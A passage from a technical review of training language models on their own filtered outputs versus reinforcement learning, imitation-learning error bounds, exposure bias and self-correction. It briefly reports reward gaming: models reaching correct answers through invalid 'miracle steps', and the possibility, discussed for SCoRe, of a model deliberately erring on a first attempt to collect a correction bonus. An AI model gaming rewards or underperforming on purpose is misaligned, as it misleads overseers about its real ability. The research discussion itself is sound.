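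Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) follows the same pattern with graded scores, and raises the passing mark as training goes on. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST's scoring to pass or fail and applied the method to Google's PaLM 2 models. In mathematics and programming, training on the models' own filtered solutions worked better than training on human-written ones. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfitted to a small set of problems. *OptProver* (2026) also reports shrinking gains in theorem proving, with the largest gain in the first round and mostly hard problems left for later rounds.

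### The link to reinforcement learning

With scores of 0 and 1, imitating the successes is already a form of RL. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers question *x* correctly, and let *r* be 1 for a correct answer *y* and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises *p* fastest, is

$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\big|\;r=1\big]$$

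The first step uses the identity ∇π = π∇log π. In the second step, wrong answers contribute zero, so the average over all answers is the average over correct answers multiplied by the fraction that are correct. The right-hand side is therefore the SFT gradient on the correct answers, scaled by the success rate. Zelikman and colleagues used this argument to describe STaR as an approximation to RL.

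The factor *p* sets how much each question counts. If developers keep every correct sample, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many targets as one it solves 10% of the time. Keeping the same number of correct samples for each question removes this factor and gives hard questions more influence. The match with RL is also exact only for the first update after sampling. RL soon draws new samples, while expert iteration usually trains on the old ones for many more steps.

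RL that uses advantages also gives failures a negative weight. In the painkiller example, the two passing answers get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each, instead of the filter's 1 and 0. GRPO usually also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the scores, giving about +1.73 and −0.58.

Averaged over fresh samples from the current model, both sets of weights push it in the same direction, even though the filter discards the failures. Training on the failures alone with a weight of −1 would do the same, because any probability that leaves the wrong answers has to go to the right ones. The differences seen in experiments must therefore come from practical matters such as small groups of samples and repeated updates on the same batch.

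Group size matters because each update also changes the probability of answers missing from the sample. Suppose a model can start a problem with a common valid method (probability 0.65), a rare valid method (0.05) or a mistake (0.30). Training changes the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Imitating one success that used the common method raises that method's logit by 0.35 and lowers the mistake's by 0.30 and the rare method's by 0.05. Penalising one mistake lowers the mistake's logit by 0.70 and raises the common method's by 0.65 and the rare method's by 0.05. A group of eight samples misses the rare method about two times in three, and imitating the successes in such a group makes that method even rarer.

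In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split RL into its two halves, training one copy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only by rewarding correct answers and another only by penalizing wrong ones. Rewarding correct answers improved the model's first attempt, but when it had more than eight attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Penalizing wrong answers improved results at every number of attempts up to 256, and often did as well as full RL.

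### Filtering against full RL

In the first comparisons on language models, filtering did at least as well as RL. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual RL algorithm for language models, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 answers to every question and kept the distinct correct ones. Expert iteration beat PPO in most settings, though it could use ten times as many samples.

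Havrilla and colleagues think PPO had little advantage because neither method explored far beyond what the starting model could do. Given 96 attempts at each problem, most of their models solved a similar range of problems. As a caveat, they note that their score reliably checked the final answer. Earlier studies that scored answers with a learned reward model had found PPO ahead, perhaps because PPO limits how far the model can drift when trained on a flawed score.

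Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and GRPO. Their filtering method, RAFT, drew new samples at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 problems. It came within four percentage points of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. An improved version, RAFT++, which adjusts for how much the model has changed since it produced the samples and limits the size of each update, nearly closed the gap. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its answers had become much less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

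Xiong and colleagues also found evidence against training on every failure. In a simpler form of RL that gives each wrong answer a score of −1, including questions on which every sample failed made training worse. GRPO ignores such questions, and they attribute most of its lead over the simpler method to this.

A later experiment found a much larger gap. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, gave rejection sampling and GRPO the same counting puzzles and answer checker. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers per question from the untrained model in a single round and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Chaudhry searched over nine training settings for rejection sampling on each set of questions, but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 points higher on all three sets of training questions. On the main set, rejection sampling left the model's accuracy roughly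 unchanged.

| Experiment | Before training | Imitating successes | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K, 7B model after SFT | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Same study, GSM8K, 7B model without SFT | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| Same study, SVAMP, 7B model without SFT | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B model, RAFT | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Same study, 7B model, RAFT++ | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
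| Chaudhry, 4B model, sampled once | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Same study, 4B model, three rounds of sampling | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The two recent results are compatible because Chaudhry trained for several passes on samples from at most 100 questions, while Xiong and colleagues kept drawing new samples. Resampling from the improved model, for three rounds in total, closed about 30% of the gap Chaudhry found. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failures, but it could also come from other differences, since GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples on that set of questions.

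Easy questions also dominated the filtered data. Hard questions made up a third of Chaudhry's mixed training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples. Most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard questions. Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of correct samples per question might have helped rejection sampling.

Other experiments better isolate the effect of learning from failures. *NFT* (2025) adds the model's wrong answers to a supervised method and gets results comparable to GRPO's, well above supervised training on successes alone. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models of three sizes to judge which of several programs is correct. Learning from failures as well as successes helped all three sizes about equally in picking the best program. It helped the larger models more when they had to rank all the programs, and it made their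 training more stable. So failures carry useful information, and a developer can use it without a full RL system.

### Answers the model never samples

A filter can only keep what the model produces. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that rejection sampling trains the model towards the starting model's distribution, with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. In the example with two valid methods, their probabilities would rise from 0.65 and 0.05 to about 0.93 and 0.07. In theory, filtering therefore keeps rare good answers in proportion to common ones, but a finite pool of samples may contain no rare good answers, and training can overfit to the answers it does contain.

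In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which trains AI agents on simulated scientific discovery, two rounds of expert iteration raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on three new kinds of task from 39% to 51%, but the gains were uneven. Most of the improvement came from puzzles about finding a counterfeit coin, where successes rose from 24 to 46 out of 72. On a task about working out the rules of an unknown machine, successes stayed at 14 out of 72. In experiments with a smaller model, part of the improvement came from ending tasks in a valid format, which is weak evidence of better reasoning.

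RL on the model's own samples has a similar limit. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's model solved 98% of a set of test problems before GRPO training, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't expand the range of problems it could solve.

The hints in STaR are one way around this. The critic gives the model the correct answer, and the model can then often write reasoning that reaches it. This brings the method closer to correction, but in preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that revealing the answer led to many more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning.

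### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even without hints, a check on the final answer passes some bad reasoning. A filter that looks for a liver warning would pass a painkiller answer that gives the warning and then recommends a dangerous dose. In mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer despite a useless step or two errors that cancel out.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model imitates its own correct solutions. They first fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training instead on the smaller model's own correct solutions to the same problems worked as well as doubling the number of problems, probably because a model learns solutions in its own style more easily. But adding more and more correct solutions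 to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made results worse.

The researchers suspected that the model was learning spurious steps, meaning wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. To test this, they added more such steps to the correct solutions. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them, even though every solution still reached the right answer.

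To fix this, they used failed solutions and found where each one went wrong. From each point in a failed solution, they had the model try several times to finish the problem. If it succeeds 60% of the time from just before a step and 10% of the time from just after it, that step has an advantage of −0.5. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a good solution to a failed one cut off at its first bad step. This worked as well as training only on correct solutions to eight times as many problems. It also raised the accuracy of the model that had learned the inserted steps by more than 6 points, which suggests that the model had unlearned some of them.

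The eightfold figure counts problems and excludes the extra attempts needed to locate the bad steps. Locating those steps was essential, since ordinary DPO, which contrasts a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one, did no better than SFT. In a toy task, the method failed when the starting model had trained for too long, because the model's attempts to finish a solution relied on the same memorised shortcut they were supposed to expose. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

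Outcome-based RL also rewards lucky solutions. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained only on final-answer scores. Some of its solutions contained invalid steps and then suddenly stated the right answer. When the model had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where this happened, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model may have memorised some of these answers. Scoring the whole solution against a list of requirements for each problem made these jumps 71% less common.

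One advantage of RL over filtering is that it also trains the model on its failures. If a bad habit succeeds on one question by luck and fails on the next, a filter keeps only the lucky success, while RL also penalises the failure.

It is unclear how often this matters. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning, and only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Some developers filter for sound reasoning anyway. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images for robots, the developers ran a round of rejection sampling between two stages of RL. They used a language model to reject samples whose reasoning took shortcuts, and they favoured questions on which repeated samples agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the roughly one million examples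 that passed.

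## Why does it matter whose mistakes are corrected?

Expert iteration trains a model on text it wrote itself. A model that imitates corrections may instead learn from corrections of an older model's mistakes, or from answers a critic wrote from scratch. When the model is used, however, it has to continue from its own words.

### How a small error grows

Roboticists call the imitation of an expert's recorded actions behaviour cloning, and SFT on a teacher's answers is the same procedure applied to text. A policy trained on many hours of recordings of a driver staying in the middle of a lane steers almost correctly, but a slight error takes the car near the kerb. The recordings contain no examples of steering away from the kerb, so the policy's next action is little better than a guess. Similarly, a model trained to imitate flawless solutions has no examples of how to recover after its first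 arithmetic slip.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let *T* be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let *J*(π) be a policy's expected total cost. If the trained policy π disagrees with the expert π\* in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

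Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for why the bound grows with the square of *T*, the number of steps. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). In the worst case it never recovers, so it loses all *T* − *t* + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying this loss by its probability and adding over every *t* gives an expected loss below *T*²ε.

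For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound on extra lost steps is 100. No policy can lose more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the exact worst case, a policy that copies the expert 99% of the time loses about 37 steps. On a ten-step task it would lose about 0.5, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 70.

Sequence prediction can go wrong in the same way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, then has to predict from its own previous output. The formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes at the same length and error rate. The formula applies to a sequence in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels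 it.

### DAgger, line by line

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to give the learner examples from the situations it actually gets into:

1. Start with an empty dataset *D* and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round *i*, let the expert act with probability β*ᵢ* at each step and the current policy π̂*ᵢ* act otherwise.
3. Run this mixture for *T* steps, as many times as needed, and record every situation it reaches.
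4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
5. Add these situations and the expert's actions to *D*, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂*ᵢ*₊₁, on all of *D*.
7. After *N* rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The expert usually does all the acting in the first round, which makes that round plain behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues found that it often works best to let the learned policy do all the acting from the second round on. The car then drifts towards the kerb while the driver records how to steer at each moment, so the next policy has examples of getting back to the middle of the lane.

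How much this helps depends on how expensive a mistake is. Let *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) be the expected cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* and letting the expert finish the task. The recoverability constant *u* is a number such that, for every action in every situation the learner reaches,

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\le u$$

In words, a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger's guarantee is that, after enough rounds, one of its policies satisfies

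$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here ε_*N* is the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve on the situations collected over all *N* rounds. The last term stays bounded as *T* grows.

The proof hands the task from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At each handover, the learner already controls the earlier steps and the expert still controls the later ones. The handover adds cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then at most *u*. With 100 steps, a 1% rate of disagreement and *u* = 1, the handovers add 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. The advantage shrinks as recovery becomes more expensive:

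| Most that one mistake can cost | Cloning bound, *T*²ε | Main term of the DAgger bound, *uT*ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 10 |
| All 100 steps | 100 | 100 |

The table uses an error rate of 0.01 for both methods, but cloning's is measured in situations the expert visits and DAgger's in situations the learner reaches, which may be stranger and harder to learn. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, with unlimited runs in each. Still, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

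### When nobody can recover

Asking the expert what to do next doesn't help much if even the expert cannot undo the mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves this for tasks with a finite number of situations, |*S*|. For any learning method, there is some task on which the learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times |*S*|*T*²/*N*, where *N* is the number of trajectories. This holds even if the learner can question the expert throughout its own *N* attempts. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, so DAgger cannot improve on that rate in the worst case.

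The 2020 result is stronger than the older examples of compounding error because its bound covers every method of learning from the same amount of data. Ross and Bagnell's example showed how badly a policy with a given error rate can do, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves that example perfectly after seeing one expert trajectory.

The proof depends on a situation that gives no reward and that nobody, including the expert, can leave. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call this construction pathological, since a human driver can usually get a drifting car back into its lane. They therefore restore the recoverability assumption, with μ as its constant. A learner that can question the expert can then reduce its shortfall to the order of μ|*S*|*T*/*N*, while a learner with only recordings still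 faces |*S*|*T*²/*N* on some tasks. Doubling the task's length therefore doubles the best guaranteed limit on the shortfall for the first learner and quadruples it for the second.

Some real tasks do have traps, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability often fails where a single error can be very costly. In their method, the expert takes over only when the learner's next action would cost more than a threshold *p*. If the learner would cross the threshold in a fraction δ of steps, its extra cost is at most *pT* + δε*T*². With 100 steps, and *p*, δ and ε all at 0.01, the bound is 2. With a threshold of zero, the expert takes over at every costly disagreement, and the bound returns to the one for cloning. The method came close to expert performance in a driving simulator and on Atari games with much less expert help than earlier methods needed.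 But it relies on an estimate of how much each mistake would cost, and a critic of open-ended text may have no good way to make one.

### When plain cloning is enough

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning can avoid any dependence on length. Their result applies to log loss, which is the objective that SFT already uses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for a model that chooses among a finite set Π of candidate policies. If one candidate matches the expert exactly, then after training on *n* expert sequences, with probability at least 1 − δ,

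$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The Hellinger distance *D_H* compares the probabilities that the two policies give to whole sequences, and δ is now the chance that the bound fails. If each finished sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most *D_H* below the expert's. For a million candidates, 1,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, the bound limits this gap to at most about 0.18, whether the sequences are 100 or 10,000 tokens long.

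This is compatible with the *T*²ε bound, which takes the error rate as given. A sequence of 1,000 tokens contains ten times as many training examples as one of 100. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, its average error per token is therefore roughly a tenth as large, which offsets the extra chances to go wrong.

The assumptions are demanding. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy, and the score for a whole sequence must have a fixed maximum. The set of candidate policies must also not grow with the length of the sequence, which is reasonable when one network chooses every token. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case allows up to one point per step and a separate rule for each step, so longer tasks have both a higher maximum score and more to learn. With both factors included, Foster and colleagues' bound again grows with the square of the sequence length.

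### What asking the expert can still add

Cloning is hard to beat when the expert's effort is measured in whole trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one situation at random and asks the expert to label only that one. It can update the policy with that label before requesting another, so the expert doesn't have to label a hundred situations that the policy already handles.

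Such labels probably cost more than recorded ones, because the expert has to judge a situation out of context. Li and Zhang prove that their method has the better guarantee as long as such a label costs well under *R*/μ times as much as a recorded one, where *R* is the maximum total reward and μ is the most that a single mistake can lose. If a task is worth up to 1,000 points and a mistake loses at most 10, the label has to cost well under 100 times as much. In four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

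Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can grow with length again when the model cannot represent the expert's policy, as when developers train a small student model to copy a much larger teacher. If the best policy available to the student is at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the teacher, next-token training on sequences of 100 tokens can produce a policy at a squared distance on the order of 0.1. Having the teacher label the situations the student reaches doesn't automatically fix this, because they prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same problem, including those used in online imitation learning.

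The student may do better if it learns something simpler than the teacher's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) have it learn the teacher's value function, which is the expected reward from taking an action and then acting as the teacher would. For example, a teacher may choose between two equally good actions according to some complicated habit. The student would have to learn that habit to copy the policy, but not to learn that both actions have the same value.

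Viano and colleagues prove that a student able to represent these values can match the teacher's performance without seeing a reward, if it can query the teacher for actions along its own trajectories. They also prove that recorded trajectories alone are not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, their method did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. The gap was largest when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's.

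It is unclear how far results from robotics apply to text. A robot chooses from a continuous range of movements, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors from cloning an expert can grow exponentially with sequence length in this setting, even in seemingly harmless systems. When a model chooses from a fixed set of tokens, the errors grow at most polynomially. Even for robots, cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough.

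### Teaching a language model to repair its answers

Self-correction is a direct way to test whose mistakes a model should practise on. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then try each one again. The second prompt said there might be an error, whether or not there was one. Before any extra training, the second attempts were less accurate than the first because the model changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

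The researchers first tried imitation. For Pair-SFT, they sampled attempts from the untrained model, paired its wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems, and used SFT to teach the model to follow a wrong answer with a correct one. They also applied STaR, which here meant keeping only the second attempts that repaired a wrong first attempt. To discourage needless changes, they tried adding examples in which both attempts were correct.

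| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues tracked how often a model corrected wrong answers during Pair-SFT. As training went on, the model more often corrected wrong answers from a fixed set of first attempts, which it had produced before training, even on problems outside the training set. But it corrected mistakes in its current first attempts much less often. The model had become better at fixing its old mistakes, but by then it was making different ones. Having fewer mistakes to correct probably doesn't explain the drop, since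 Pair-SFT barely changed first-attempt accuracy.

The final result in the table is less stark, because Pair-SFT repaired slightly more problems than the untrained model did, and most of its improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. There is clearer evidence from programming. Kumar and colleagues trained another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and tested it on faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT raised the share it repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model tried to improve its own programs on another test, HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts, whereas the untrained model's accuracy rose by 3.0 points.

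The imitating models also learned to change very little. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of an answer, while the fine-tuned ones often returned the same answer. Pair-SFT with correct pairs was the extreme case, where no answer in the test changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training a model on its own mistakes isn't always enough to teach it to correct them. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary RL to train a model on its own first attempts, rewarding it when its second attempt was correct. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn this reward by learning to repair answers, or by learning to get the first answer right and then repeat it. The two strategies score equally well on the training problems, and repeating an answer seems easier to learn.

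Their remedy, Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning (SCoRe), makes repetition less profitable in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for the second attempt, and a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to the untrained model's. Since it can't improve the first answer much, it has to learn to change it. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

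$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, repairing a wrong answer gives a total reward of 3, two correct attempts give 2, and spoiling a correct answer gives −1. A model could therefore gain more reward by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose and then correcting it. There is little sign that the model did this, since its first attempts improved by 7.4 points in mathematics and fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval.

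After training with SCoRe, second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than first attempts in mathematics and 12.2 points higher on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues describe the mathematics result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because before training, second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than first attempts. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers, which rose from 7.9% of problems to 15.2%.

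Kumar and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. With the full method, accuracy in mathematics rose by 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second. When they trained the model only on single attempts, it fell by 2.4 points. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage, 2.6 without the bonus, and 0.2 without fresh first attempts from the current model. Replacing RL with STaR in the second stage left a gain of 2.2 points but lowered the accuracy of both attempts. The test had 500 problems, so two points is ten problems, and the smaller differences may be noise. Among the versions that still included training on second attempts, the gain was smallest when training didn't use the current model's own mistakes.

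DAgger would have an expert write new corrections for each version of the model. None of these experiments did this, although Li, Qiang and colleagues have since tried it with software agents. SCoRe needed only a program that could check the final answer, but it needed one for every training problem.

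## How much are language models harmed by training only on text free of their own errors?

Language models usually learn through teacher forcing, which means predicting each word of a document from the real words before it. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own words, and this mismatch with training is called exposure bias. Because teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, the quadratic bound gives the worst-case damage from this mismatch. Researchers have disagreed since 2015 about how much damage it does in practice.

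### A mismatch and a prediction

Two groups tried to remove the mismatch in 2015. Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling, which replaces more and more of the real preceding words with the model's own predictions as training goes on. The target stays the same, so it can be wrong for the new context. If the document reads "the dog barked at the postman" and the model's word "slept" replaces "barked", the next target is still "at". Under DAgger, an expert would choose how to continue from "the dog slept". Ranzato and colleagues used RL, so their model practised continuing from its own words and learned from a score for the whole sequence.

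Both groups expected the mismatch to make errors accumulate along the text. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction separately from the mismatch itself in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*. Translation systems usually did worse on the second half of a sentence than on the first, and many researchers blamed accumulating errors. The team trained systems to write sentences from right to left. In English, German and Chinese, the first half was still translated better, even though the system now wrote it last. In Japanese, the second half was better in both writing directions. Much of the difference between halves therefore came from the structure of the language.

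The researchers then gave each system the correct preceding words while it translated. Both halves of each translation improved, and the half written later improved more, so earlier errors had been causing later ones. But for systems writing from left to right, supplying the correct words closed only 18% of the gap between the halves for translation between German and English, though it closed 63% for English to Chinese.

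### A small loss or a growing one?

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the prediction by having a model trained on Wikipedia continue either a real opening or one it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the real openings should have led to much better continuations, especially when the openings were long. On automatic measures of quality and variety, the difference was about 1% or less, and it did not grow with the length of the opening. For the longest openings, human raters gave the continuations an average quality score of 3.61 out of 5 when the opening was real and 3.59 when the model had written it.

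The model could also recover from much worse openings. When the researchers shuffled the words of a real opening, the continuation scored 6% to 10% lower on overlap with real text. This drop shrank as the model wrote further past the shuffled part.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They applied the theory of behaviour cloning to text and derived that a model with an average error of ε per token on real text has a total error over *T* tokens between *T*ε, if errors do not accumulate, and *T*²ε. They then measured the errors of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that the total grew faster than the length of the text.

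The two results are easier to compare because both groups measured a similar ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{average error in contexts the model wrote}}{\text{average error in real contexts}}$$

The error here is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones. A ratio of 1 means the model's own words don't increase its error. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real text, so each group used another model as the standard.

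| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A small transformer | GPT-2 |
| Standard of correctness | The larger transformer that wrote its training data | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Length | Mostly 20 to 60 tokens after a short prompt | Up to 512 tokens |
| Distance | Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which have a maximum | KL divergence, which has none |
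| Ratio with plain sampling | 1.00 to 1.03 | 1.39 |

Text length explains part of the difference. If GPT-2's excess error rose steadily to 39% over about 500 tokens, it would average only about 5% over the first 60. But He and colleagues saw no upward trend, so the choice of measure must contribute too. Suppose the correct probability of a word is 0.5, and a flawed context lowers the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.0001. That word's contribution to total variation rises by 2%, while its contribution to the KL divergence more than doubles. KL divergence is therefore much more sensitive to a model giving very low probability to a likely word.

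Excess error also depends on how the model picks its words. With identical training, GPT-2's excess error was 61% when it always took the most probable next word and 25% when it sampled more randomly than usual. Always taking the most probable word often made GPT-2 repeat one sentence over and over, which Arora and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. The reference model may also be an unreliable standard for such repetitive text, since Wikipedia contains little like it.

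Even the higher estimate, a ratio of 1.39, means only 39% more error than with no accumulation, while the upper bound would allow about 500 times as much. The ratio is also a poor measure of text quality. He and colleagues point out that a model that completely ignored its context would have no exposure bias. One model they tested, trained without teacher forcing, did better after its own openings than after real ones, yet its text was worse overall.

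### Why 99% accuracy doesn't mean 37% success

A simple calculation makes long outputs look hopeless. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. But the same formula also shows how much a small improvement can help. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps *H* that a model with accuracy *p* can complete with probability *s*:

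$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At even odds, a model with 99% accuracy completes 69 steps and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 693.

The calculation assumes that no error is ever repaired. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper that plants errors in models' reasoning, distinguishes between ignoring the error, correcting it and building on it. Only building on it fits the assumption. If a model made a new error on 1% of steps but repaired half of its outstanding errors at each step, it would have about a 98% chance of being on track after 100 steps.

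The calculation can also be too optimistic, because one error may make the next more likely. This doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, since the error rate rises only after the first mistake, but it matters when a task can tolerate a few mistakes. With a constant error rate of 1%, a model filling in 100 forms makes one mistake on average. If the first mistake raised the rate to 10% for all the remaining forms, the average would be about four.

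Nor are all steps equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, such as a factual claim or a change of topic, and that the rest are easy to predict from the words around them. They propose

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens, and *e* is the error rate of each kind. With an error rate of 1% on every token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. If the only errors were on 90 key tokens, still at 1% each, the chance would be 40%.

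That improvement comes from removing most of the errors. If the same ten expected errors all fell on the 90 key tokens, the chance of a perfect text would be no better than before. The argument therefore depends on the number of key decisions growing more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but have not measured. Their evidence comes from separate earlier studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one benchmark.

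### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes make it less accurate. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

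Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

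With an entirely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in large models as well as small ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

Larger models may still be vulnerable, because they are better at continuing patterns. This ability is why a few worked examples in a prompt improve a model's answers, but it may also lead a model to continue a history full of wrong sums with more wrong sums. The model may then be making a reasonable prediction about a familiar kind of text, one whose author keeps making mistakes, whereas exposure bias is usually described as a problem of unfamiliar contexts.

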